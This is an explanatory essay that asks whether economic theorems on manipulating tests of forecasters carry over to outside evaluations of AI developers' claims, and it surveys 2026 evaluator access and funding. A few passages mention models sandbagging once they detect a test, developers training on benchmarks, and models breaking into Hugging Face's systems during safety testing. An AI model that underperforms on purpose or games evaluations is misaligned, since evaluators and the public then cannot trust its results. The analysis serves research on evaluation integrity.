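# Do the manipulation results for tests of forecasters apply to third-party tests of AI developers' claims?

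## Testing a forecaster and testing an AI developer

Since the late 1990s, economists have studied whether a test can distinguish a forecaster who knows the subject from one who doesn't. The forecaster announces probabilities for future events, and a tester checks them against what happens. The best-known results are negative. Under broad conditions, an ignorant forecaster can use a lottery to choose what to announce and almost surely pass the test, whatever happens. Later theorems describe conditions under which the test works.

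AI developers make claims about their own systems that few outsiders can verify, for instance that a model reasons like a graduate student or is very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe. Independent organizations now test some of these claims. Like those who test forecasters, they face a claimant who wants to pass, so the economists' theorems might apply to their tests too.

### The forecaster and the tester

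In the standard model, the world produces one outcome per period, written 0 or 1, such as a dry day or a rainy day. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) defines a theory as a complete assignment of probabilities to infinite sequences of these outcomes. In Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability*, the tester first designs a test. The forecaster sees the test and announces a theory, P. The data then arrive, and the test returns "pass" or "reject". In effect, the tester has divided all possible sequences into a set A(P) that counts as consistent with P and a remainder that refutes it.

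Suppose a forecaster announces that rain falls each day with probability 70%, independently of other days, and the tester agrees to accept if between 65% and 75% of the next 1,000 days are rainy. If the announcement is correct, the chance that the share of rainy days falls outside that range is below one in a thousand. Such a test "accepts the truth", meaning that an expert who reports the true probabilities is very likely to pass. The general condition is P(A(P)) ≥ 1 − ε, where P is the reported probability distribution, A(P) is the set of outcomes for which the test accepts that report, and ε is the small risk of wrongful rejection that the tester tolerates.

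A tester can make two errors: failing a true expert and passing an ignorant forecaster. Either error is easy to avoid on its own. A tester who passes everybody never fails a true expert. A tester who demands exactly 700 rainy days will catch nearly every ignorant guess, but will also fail the true expert about 97 times in 100. With the calibration test, a tester can keep the first error rare without any theory of the weather. The test checks that rain falls on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%, and likewise for every other figure. Pomatto cites a 1982 result by the statistician Philip Dawid that a forecaster who predicts from the true law passes this test with probability one.

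The second error is harder to control because an ignorant forecaster can guess strategically. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that experts want a reputation for knowledge, which depends on the test's verdict. Paying forecasters according to how useful their advice proves might avoid the problem, but Pomatto notes that such contracts are often unavailable. The forecasts of a national weather service, for example, have no single user, and a scientific theory may not bear on any well-defined decision. Without such contracts, the tester can only pass or fail the forecaster, who has every reason to aim for a pass.

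Economists predict what such a person will do by assigning payoffs to the possible outcomes. Suppose passing is worth 10, being rejected −5, and staying away 0. The expected payoff of taking the test is the average of the first two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the true expert in the rain example, it is slightly less than 10. Anyone whose chance of passing exceeds one third expects to do better by taking the test than by staying away.

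An ignorant forecaster can estimate that chance from a prior belief, the probabilities a person holds before seeing any data. A forecaster who thinks the true rate of rain is equally likely to be 70% or 40%, and who announces 70%, will pass about half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.5. A forecaster with no prior cannot calculate this expected payoff. Such a person is usually modeled as using worst-case evaluation, an idea of the statistician Abraham Wald, which judges each course of action by its lowest expected payoff over all possibilities. By that standard, announcing 70% scores about −5, since the true rate might be 40%, so the forecaster does not take the test.

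The same forecaster could instead toss a coin and announce 70% on heads and 40% on tails. The chance of passing is then about one half whichever of the two rates is true, so the worst-case payoff rises from −5 to 2.5. The test is now worth taking, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about rain. Economists call this strategic randomization. The coin toss helps only when there are just two possible rates, but the impossibility theorems provide lotteries that pass with high probability on every sequence of data. A test that such a lottery can pass is called manipulable.

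Manipulability matters because it defeats screening, the practice of offering terms that informed experts accept and uninformed experts refuse. In Pomatto's version, the terms are a reward for passing, a penalty for rejection and the option to stay out. If uninformed experts cannot protect themselves by choosing forecasts at random, their worst-case payoff is negative and only informed experts take part. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) shows that tying payments more closely to how a theory fares against data does not fix a manipulable arrangement, because such payments still fail to separate informed strategic experts from uninformed ones.

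### What developers claim

A capability claim states that a system can or cannot do something. A safety claim states that the system will not cause a given harm, or will cause it at no more than a given rate. Both are usually less precise than a forecast.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose comparing what a developer claims about a model's capabilities with what the developer measured. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly 65% of the time. They judge that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but largely fails to support the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. Developers have drawn such broader conclusions from GPQA scores. A forecaster in the economic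 model cannot overextend a result in this way, because a theory already gives a probability to everything the tester might observe.

Safety claims have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its abilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes that "safer than its predecessor" means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

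Anthropic's risk reports include both a safety claim and a capability claim. The safety claim, in the February 2026 report, was that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument for this claim. The capability claim, in the August report, was that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had not yet reached an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

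METR's reviewers reached that split verdict by examining an argument and the non-public evidence for it, so what they could conclude depended heavily on what Anthropic let them see. They did not wait for data to refute a probability. "Very low" is not a specific number, and a few months without incident are compatible with both a low risk and an uncomfortably high one.

### Who tests the claims in late 2026

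The evaluators include the nonprofits METR and Transluce, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models scheme against their developers or overseers. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes results for each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Large contractors have also entered the field. The consulting firm Accenture is to evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty.

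Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that outside evaluators often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had only days, down from weeks, and that they often shared a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

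Third-party evaluators gained deeper access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers). In the summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. In September, the heads of several companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the developer. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

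OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though an OpenAI board committee will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer placement of six people for four months, with a right to explain publicly what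 limits the company set.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

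Even generous access for evaluators does not guarantee that the public can check the outcome. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. Readers of the published assessment therefore have to trust METR about much of the evidence, as METR would have had to trust Anthropic without this access.

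Funding is just as unsettled. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports METR's statement that it takes no money from the leading developers, along with complaints that evaluators have close personal ties to the companies they would police. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. That rule covers the evaluator's pay, whereas the payoffs in the economic models go to the party being tested. A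 developer can still gain or lose a great deal from the findings when the evaluator has no financial stake in them.

It is unclear how much the developer has at stake. Anthropic says that safety evaluations inform whether it deploys a model and which safeguards it adds, but few responses to outside findings are on public record. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on public record. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and binding action followed in only one case. A company may fix a fault without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so these counts probably understate what developers do. They still suggest that a bad result seldom has serious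 public consequences for a developer, unlike in a model where rejection carries a definite penalty.

### The question, stated precisely

The negative theorems rest on premises, and not every theorem needs all of them. The main ones are these:

- The claimant may announce any probability law, or any law from a very broad set, and may choose it by lottery.
- The test accepts the truth, whichever law in that set is the true one.
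- The tester reaches a verdict after a limited amount of data.
- The claimant knows the test before making the announcement.
- The claimant has no influence over the data.
- An uninformed claimant knows nothing relevant and, where payoffs enter, judges them by the worst case.

Some of these premises may fail when an outside evaluator tests a developer's capability or safety claim, and a failure may help either side. An evaluator who has read a company's internal documents can dismiss some claims before running any tests, which the tester in the theorems cannot do. But a developer trains the system whose behavior supplies the data, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over the weather.

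Claimants can have two kinds of information, which are easy to confuse. Information about the world concerns the process that generates the data, such as the true chance of rain or how often a model gives dangerous advice. The tester benefits when an expert can gather more of it. In later economic models, the prospect of learning more is what separates informed experts from ignorant ones, and it makes falsification effective again.

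Information about what the tester will check, and how, works against the tester. A forecaster needs to know the rule for acceptance to design a lottery that satisfies it. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the standard model implicitly assumes this knowledge by having the tester move first. They also show that if the two sides choose simultaneously, the game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side would want to depart. Hiding the test therefore changes the problem but does not clearly solve it.

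Evaluators of AI worry about the same leak. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers may be training on it. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private for that reason. An AI system may also detect that it is being tested, a possibility the forecasting models leave out. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons to distrust safety scores, because a model that detects an evaluation may sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

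One activity can yield both sorts of information. A developer who runs a public benchmark a hundred times during training learns where the model is weak and what the benchmark rewards. An outsider cannot tell from the final score alone which information the developer used.

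## Why an ignorant forecaster can pass a finite test

The ignorant forecaster in the impossibility theorems has studied the test but knows nothing about the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra first proved that such a forecaster can pass the calibration test. Later authors extended the result to every test that accepts the truth and reaches its verdict by a fixed date.

### How to pass the calibration test

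Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, measures miscalibration by grouping days according to their forecast. Let T be the number of days, n(d) the number of days with forecast d, and r(d) the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |r(d) − d|,

where the sum runs over every forecast the forecaster used. Suppose that in 100 days a forecaster says 70% on 60 days, of which 45 are rainy, and 20% on 40 days, of which 4 are rainy. The first group is off by 5 percentage points and the second by 10, so K = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

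People who sincerely report mistaken beliefs do badly on this score. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came about 12% of the time. A forecaster who cares only about K can score much better than these pundits, who were trying to make accurate or at least interesting forecasts.

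In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the weather. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster picks each forecast at random, Nature must choose the weather without knowing which forecast was picked. Foster and Vohra proved that some way of randomizing brings the forecasts as close to calibration as the forecaster likes, on every possible sequence of weather.

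A simple version of their method, which Pomatto presents, uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The forecaster counts as calibrated if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps track of how many rainy days the 25% days have above half, and how many the 75% days have below half. Suppose the forecaster has announced 25% on 60 days, of which 36 were rainy, and 75% on 40 days, of which 16 were rainy. The 25% days then have 6 rainy days too many, and the 75% days have 4 too few. For the next day, the forecaster announces 25% with probability 4/10 and 75% with probability 6/10, so the forecast with the larger error is less likely to be chosen. Once either forecast's error has disappeared, the forecaster announces that forecast.

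The forecaster chooses the odds so that Nature gains nothing from either rain or a dry day. Rain adds half a day to the error of 6 if the forecaster has said 25%, and takes half a day off the error of 4 if the forecaster has said 75%. Weighted by the size of the errors, the expected harm is 0.4 × ½ × 6 = 1.2 and the expected benefit is 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2. A dry day reverses the two effects, and they cancel again. The accumulated error therefore grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of days, so as a share of all days it shrinks toward zero. The same method works with a finer scale of forecasts.

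### What calibration leaves out

One reply is that calibration was always a weak standard. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who says 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days is not calibrated, although those forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

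The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, separates these cases. It is 0.25 for the constant forecast, 0 for the perfect one and 0.01 for the third. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use a classic decomposition of this score into calibration, computed with squared gaps, and refinement, which measures how well the forecaster sorts the days into groups with different weather. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee good calibration, but expertise shows in the refinement. (An onlooker can borrow even that. Foster and Hart describe procedures that use another forecaster's announcements to achieve a Brier score no worse than that forecaster's refinement score.)

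Requiring a low refinement score would not solve the tester's problem, though. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the true expert also says 50% every day and scores 0.25. A cutoff below 0.25 would fail that expert, and a tester who knows nothing about the climate cannot know which cutoff is fair.

The tester might instead add more calibration checks. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain. A constant 50% forecast of rain is right on average, both over all days and over even-numbered days, but it is badly wrong on days that follow two dry ones. A tester could therefore check those days separately, along with any other subsets that seem useful. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that this fails as well, because for any countable list of such checks, even the list of all checks a computer program could carry out, some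 randomized method eventually passes every one on every sequence of data.

### Every test with a deadline

Foster and Vohra credit Alvaro Sandroni with showing in 2003 that many tests unrelated to calibration also fail to screen out an ignorant forecaster. His theorem covers finite tests, which return a verdict after a set number of periods.

Suppose a test lasts one day, the tester tolerates a 5% risk of rejecting a true expert, and the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. If the tester rejected this forecast whenever it rained, an expert who correctly said 50% would fail half the time. The same would happen if the tester rejected it whenever it stayed dry. The tester must therefore accept the forecast whatever happens, so anyone can pass by saying 50%.

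If a test lasts ten days, there are 1,024 possible weather histories, and a theory of fair coin tosses gives each the same probability. The tester can therefore reject that theory on 51 of them and still keep the risk of wrongful rejection below 5%. An ignorant forecaster who always announces fair coin tosses would fail if one of those 51 histories occurred. The forecaster can remove this weakness by choosing among theories at random, because the histories that refute one theory need not refute the others.

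The most general form of the result for finite data is in Olszewski and Sandroni's *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, which came out in a journal in 2009. It has these premises:

- The forecaster may announce any law in a paradigm Λ, the set of probability laws that the tester is willing to consider, and Λ is convex and compact.
- The test accepts the truth for every law in Λ, with a risk of wrongful rejection of at most ε.
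- The tester has data for a finite number of periods, m.
- The forecaster knows the test and may choose a theory by lottery.

Then for every m and every δ > 0, there is a lottery over theories with which the forecaster avoids rejection through period m with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whichever law in Λ generates the data. With ε at 5% and δ at 0.1%, an ignorant forecaster can avoid rejection for the first million days with a probability of at least 94.9%. The lottery depends on the test and on m, but requires no knowledge of the process.

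A paradigm is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. A mixture of two laws generates data as if a single secret coin toss had decided which of them would produce all of it. Compactness means, roughly, that a sequence of laws in the paradigm cannot converge to a law outside it. The set of all probability laws has both properties. For each sequence of data, it also includes a law that makes that sequence certain, so with this paradigm the guarantee holds for every sequence. The set of exchangeable laws, under which the order of the outcomes carries no information, is also convex and compact.

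Convexity explains why the forecaster can do much better here than by tossing a coin between two rates of rain, 70% and 40%. The coin toss gave only about an even chance of passing, because the forecaster had to choose one of the two theories. In a convex paradigm, the forecaster can also announce their mixture: "the rate is 70% forever or 40% forever, with equal probability". If the mixture were true, the tester would have to accept it 95% of the time. Each rate accounts for half of the mixture, so the announcement must pass at least 90% of the time under either one. The mixture commits the forecaster to almost nothing, but it is a complete theory, so a tester who has promised to accept any true law has no grounds for excluding it.

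Earlier theorems limited the tester. Sandroni's, for example, covered only tests that use the forecasts made along the observed history. Olszewski and Sandroni let the tester examine the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have predicted in circumstances that never arose.

### The game against Nature

The proof rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The theorem's role is easiest to see in Hart's account of calibration. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy, including the odds of any lottery Nature uses, could easily be calibrated. Each day the forecaster would work out the probability of rain and round it to the nearest 10%, so a forecast of 70% would stand for a true probability between 65% and 75%. Over many days with the same forecast, the share of rainy days would come within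 about 5 points of the average true probability, and with rounding, the forecast would be off by at most 10 points.

So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of Nature. By the minimax theorem, a single strategy must then exist that guarantees an equally good result against all of them. This step is valid because both players have a finite number of strategies and may choose among them at random. It doesn't hold in general, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. Hart also shows that with N possible forecasts, N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration score of at most 1/N. With ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days therefore keep the expected error to at most 10 percentage points, however the weather turns out.

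Olszewski and Sandroni's proof for arbitrary tests follows the same path:

1. Replace the test with a version that stops at period m and rejects a theory only if the first m outcomes already ensure that the original test would reject it. This version never rejects more often than the original, so it still accepts the truth.
2. Set up a game in which Nature chooses a law P from Λ to generate the data, and the forecaster chooses a lottery ζ over theories. Write V(P, ζ) for the probability of passing, given the chance in both the data and the lottery. The forecaster wants V to be high and Nature wants it to be low.
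3. Let Nature move first, in full view. The forecaster replies by announcing P itself. Since the test accepts the truth, V is at least 1 − ε.
4. Now let Nature choose P by lottery. A lottery over laws is itself a law, and because Λ is convex it belongs to Λ. The forecaster can announce it and again pass with probability at least 1 − ε, so Nature gains nothing by randomizing.
5. Reverse the order of moves. A version of the minimax theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1953 allows for infinitely many strategies, provided that Λ is compact and V changes smoothly with P. The verdict depends on only m outcomes, so a slight change in P changes V only slightly, and the conditions hold. There is therefore a single lottery ζ for which V is at least 1 − ε − δ against every P in Λ.

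An ignorant forecaster can pass mainly because the test must accept every true law, so the forecaster has a passing reply to anything Nature might do. The continuity in step 5 comes from the deadline. Choosing the test at random makes no difference if the forecaster knows the odds, because a random choice among tests that accept the truth also accepts the truth.

The proof establishes that a winning lottery exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the search can be enormous. By Foster and Vohra's count, someone who picks one of eleven forecasts each day for ten days has 11 to the power 1,023 possible forecasting rules, a number with more than a thousand digits. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, cite a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that is computationally demanding to manipulate. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, the same pair show that against some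 tests a very small change in the lottery can remove the forecaster's protection. These obstacles are real in general, but a tester cannot count on them, because a short, simple rule is enough to pass calibration, one of the most widely used standards, and the same is true of the next test.

### Beating a likelihood-ratio test

Statisticians often judge a theory by asking whether it gave the observed data a higher probability than some rival did. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, shows how an ignorant forecaster can pass a test of this sort. The tester picks a number of periods, n, and a benchmark law, Q, that gives every history of length n a positive probability. The forecaster announces a law P and passes if

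P(h) / Q(h) > 1,

where h is the history that occurs. In other words, the forecaster has to beat the benchmark.

The forecaster picks one of the 2ⁿ possible histories, g, uniformly at random and announces the benchmark law Q conditioned on g not occurring. The announced law gives g probability zero and makes every other history h more likely than it is under the benchmark, raising its probability from Q(h) to Q(h)/(1 − Q(g)).

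With two days and a benchmark of fair coin tosses, there are four histories, each with probability 1/4. Striking out "rain, rain" raises the other three to 1/3 each, and the forecaster then fails only if it rains on both days. The missing history was chosen at random, so it has a 1/4 chance of being the one that occurs, whatever the weather. Over n days, the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, this is 1,023/1,024, or just over 99.9%.

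More data therefore make the test easier for the ignorant forecaster. They also make the announced theory nearly worthless as a challenge to the benchmark, because after ten days of coin tosses it beats Q by a factor of only 1,024/1,023. A true expert can do worse than the ignorant forecaster. If the benchmark is correct, an expert who says so is certain to fail, because the ratio is then exactly 1.

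Requiring a wider margin would defeat this lottery. Suppose the forecaster's law must make the data at least 20 times as likely as Q does. If Q is true, no theory can pass more than 5% of the time, so no lottery over theories can either. But an expert whose correct law is close to Q would also nearly always fail. The tester can accept this only if they have some reason to exclude such laws in advance, and excluding them amounts to adopting a non-convex paradigm.

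### Forecasts made one day at a time

Many forecasters never announce a full theory. A weather service, for example, gives the chance of rain one day at a time. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) studies the tests that are possible in this situation. A test is future-independent if, whenever it rejects a theory on some date, it would also have rejected any other theory that made the same predictions up to that date. A tester who hears only one forecast a day has to use such a test. Only a future-dependent test could count it against a theory today that the theory predicts "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after."

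Their first example needs no lottery. The tester checks that the average forecast is close to the overall share of rainy days. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, the forecaster says 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share, even though the forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

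Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass every future-independent test that accepts the truth. This holds even if the tester can collect data forever. It also holds if the tester hears forecasts for a week or a year ahead, as long as the horizon is fixed. Eran Shmaya's *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008) proves the same result for tests decided only after an infinite sequence of daily forecasts, except for some mathematically exotic ones.

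A tester would like a test that accepts the truth, relies only on forecasts made so far, and defeats every strategy of choosing forecasts by lottery. Olszewski and Sandroni show that a test can have any two of these properties but not all three. Calibration tests have the first two. A test that rejects everyone has the last two, but it rejects even the true expert. To get the first and last, the tester must ask for the whole theory and use its forecasts for data not yet observed.

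The manipulation results have an exception for narrower claims. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that uses only period-by-period forecasts, accepts the truth and resists manipulation, if the process is exchangeable and the data are unlimited. With finite data, an ignorant forecaster can manipulate tests of exchangeable theories too.

### Tests without a deadline

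Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, found the first test that accepts every true law and that no lottery can reliably pass. Pomatto's slides give a simple related test, based on the old example of black and white swans. The forecaster announces a complete theory of the colors of all future swans. The tester then calculates a number n large enough that, under the theory, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a later one is black. The tester rejects the theory if this happens, so a true expert fails less than 5% of the time.

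One theory is that each swan is white with probability 99%, independently of the others. Under this theory, the chance that the first n swans are all white is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299, and a black swan is certain to appear eventually. The tester will therefore reject the theory if the first black swan appears after 299 or more white ones.

Suppose the forecaster chooses a theory by lottery. Each theory has its own n, but for any lottery there is some number N that n will almost certainly not exceed. If N white swans appear and then a black one, the theory drawn will almost certainly fail. So for every lottery, there is a sequence of swans that defeats it. The minimax proof breaks down because V is no longer continuous. As N grows, the sequence "N white swans, then a black one" agrees with "all white" for longer, yet each theory passes on "all white" and fails on the other sequence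 once N reaches n.

To find n, the tester has to know what the theory would predict after any run of white swans, including runs longer than the one that occurs, and daily forecasts do not contain this information. The test also has no useful deadline, because for any date the tester chooses, some theory cannot be rejected until after it. If a forecaster says that each swan is white with probability 99.9999%, for example, n is about three million, and the test cannot reject the theory before then. And if every swan is white, the tester can never conclude that the theory has passed.

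Dekel and Feinberg explain that a test can reject a theory in finite time and still resist manipulation, but if it must also pass theories in finite time, it has a common deadline and the impossibility result applies again. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, design a test in which the expert sets the deadline by submitting a date for delivering a sharp prediction. The test works if the expert is limited to theories whose parameters an observer could learn from data, but no such test is possible if the expert may announce any theory.

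Dekel and Feinberg's proof that their test exists relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* does not need this assumption and gives explicit formulas for its test. The method resembles the swan test but uses an infinite list of sequences instead of just "all white". Every possible finite history is the start of some sequence on the list. Whatever lottery the forecaster uses, the sequences on which it is certain to fail form a topologically large set, meaning that the remaining sequences form a countable union of sets that are full of gaps.

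A topologically large set can still be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any test that accepts the truth, and any finite list of laws that might generate the data, there is a lottery that is likely to pass on almost all the sequences those laws would produce. A forecaster who had bet on the wrong theory would fail if three million white swans were followed by a black one, but few forecasters would worry about that. Their test deters an ignorant forecaster who judges every gamble by its worst case, but someone with even a rough idea of what the data will look like may reasonably take the chance. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the test is likely to reject an uninformed expert, and they do not recommend it.

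## Why paying for falsifiable theories does not screen out the ignorant

Olszewski and Sandroni show in *Falsifiability* that paying only for falsifiable theories does not screen out ignorant experts either. Instead of relying on a verdict, the tester pays only for a theory that declares something impossible, and fines the expert if that thing happens. This is meant to exclude theories that commit the expert to very little, which the ignorant forecasters described so far used to do well. The scheme fails because an ignorant expert can choose at random what to declare impossible.

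The idea of judging theories by what they rule out comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935) that a scientific statement is one that data could conclusively refute. One black swan would refute "All swans are white", though no number of white swans could conclusively verify it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). "Unicorns exist" could be verified but not refuted, because failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. US courts also draw on Popper's criterion when they decide, under the Daubert standard of 1993, which expert testimony is "junk science".

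By Popper's strict standard, the theory that rain falls each day with probability 70%, independently of other days, is not falsifiable, because it gives every finite weather record a positive probability, even a record of a thousand dry days. Olszewski and Sandroni count a theory as falsifiable only if every finite history has some continuation to which the theory gives probability zero. This means that however much data the tester has already seen, later data could still prove the theory wrong.

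### The falsification contract

An expert who accepts the contract must deliver a falsifiable theory before any data arrive and cannot revise it later. The tester pays the expert a reward worth u. If an event that the theory ruled out ever happens, the expert pays a fine that costs them d, which is larger than u. The expert gets u if the data never contradict the theory, u − d if they do, and 0 if they decline the contract.

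Olszewski and Sandroni chose the other assumptions to make the contract as unattractive as possible to an ignorant expert. The tester never stops checking and can set the fine as high as they like. The expert knows nothing about the data, judges the contract by its worst case, and cares as much about a fine in the distant future as about one today. If even this expert accepts the contract, a less pessimistic expert will too.

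An ignorant expert who has to settle on one theory will turn down the contract. With a reward of 1 and a fine of 100, any particular theory has a worst-case payoff of −99, since some sequence of data contradicts it.

### One ball from an urn

In the simplest case, there are n possible colors, and the only observation is the color of one ball drawn from an urn. An informed expert has looked inside the urn and an ignorant one has not. To earn the reward, either expert must declare at least one color impossible.

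An informed expert does best to name the rarest color. Its share of the balls is at most 1/n, so the expected payoff is at least u − d/n. It is exactly u − d/n if all the colors are equally common. A tester who wants every informed expert to accept, whatever is in the urn, must therefore set

u ≥ d/n.

With five colors and a fine of 100, the reward has to be at least 20. But an ignorant expert can name one of the five colors at random. Whatever the urn contains, the ball drawn has that color with probability 1/5, so the expected payoff is 20 − 100/5 = 0, the same as for an informed expert who has found equal numbers of each color. If the tester raises the reward to 21, both expect a profit of 1.

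The tester could lower the reward to 19. That would drive away the ignorant expert, but also the informed expert whose urn is evenly mixed. An informed expert would still accept if they knew that some color had a share below 19%, for example that the urn contained no red balls. The falsification contract can therefore screen out the ignorant expert if the tester is willing to lose informed experts who would honestly report that no outcome is unlikely.

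Asking for bolder theories does not help. If the expert must declare three of the five colors impossible, an informed expert whose urn is evenly mixed will pay the fine with probability 3/5, and the reward has to rise to 60 for them to break even. An ignorant expert who picks three colors at random faces the same risk, so they break even again.

The contract also forces some informed experts to lie. An expert who has seen balls of every color must still call one color impossible, although they have no reason to misstate the relative odds of the others.

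### Unlimited data

A tester with a single observation has little to work with, so one might expect a longer record to expose the ignorant expert. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that it does not, even if the record never ends. For daily weather, an ignorant expert can build a theory as follows:

1. Divide the future into successive blocks of 8 days, 9 days, 10 days and so on.
2. For each block, pick one string of rainy and dry days at random, with every string of that length equally likely.
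3. Announce that each day's weather is a fair coin toss, except that none of the chosen strings will occur in its block.

The theory is falsifiable because, after any history, there are more blocks to come, and the theory rules out one string in each. Its forecasts stay close to the 50% of an ordinary coin-toss theory unless the weather has nearly completed an excluded string. If the excluded string for the first block begins with rain, for example, the forecast for the first day is a 49.8% chance of rain. If the first seven days match the string, the theory gives the eighth day zero probability of matching too.

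Whatever the weather turns out to be, the chance that the expert picked the string that occurs in the first block is 1 in 2⁸, or 1/256. For the second block it is 1/512, for the third 1/1,024, and so on. The chance that the data ever contradict the theory is therefore at most

1/256 + 1/512 + 1/1,024 + … = 1/128.

With a reward of 1 and a fine of 100, the expected cost of the fine is at most 100/128, or about 0.78. The ignorant expert's expected net payoff is therefore at least about 0.22 for every possible sequence of weather, which is more than the payoff of 0 for staying away.

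The blocks have to get longer because, if they all lasted 8 days, the expert would face a new 1/256 risk of the fine in each block. The chance of having paid it would reach one half after 177 blocks, or just under four years, and would keep rising toward certainty.

A larger fine does not help the tester, because the expert can halve the risk by adding a day to every block. If the fine is a million and the reward is still 1, the expert can start with a block of 22 days and expect to keep about 0.52. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any positive reward and any fine, some lottery over falsifiable theories has a positive expected payoff whatever the data.

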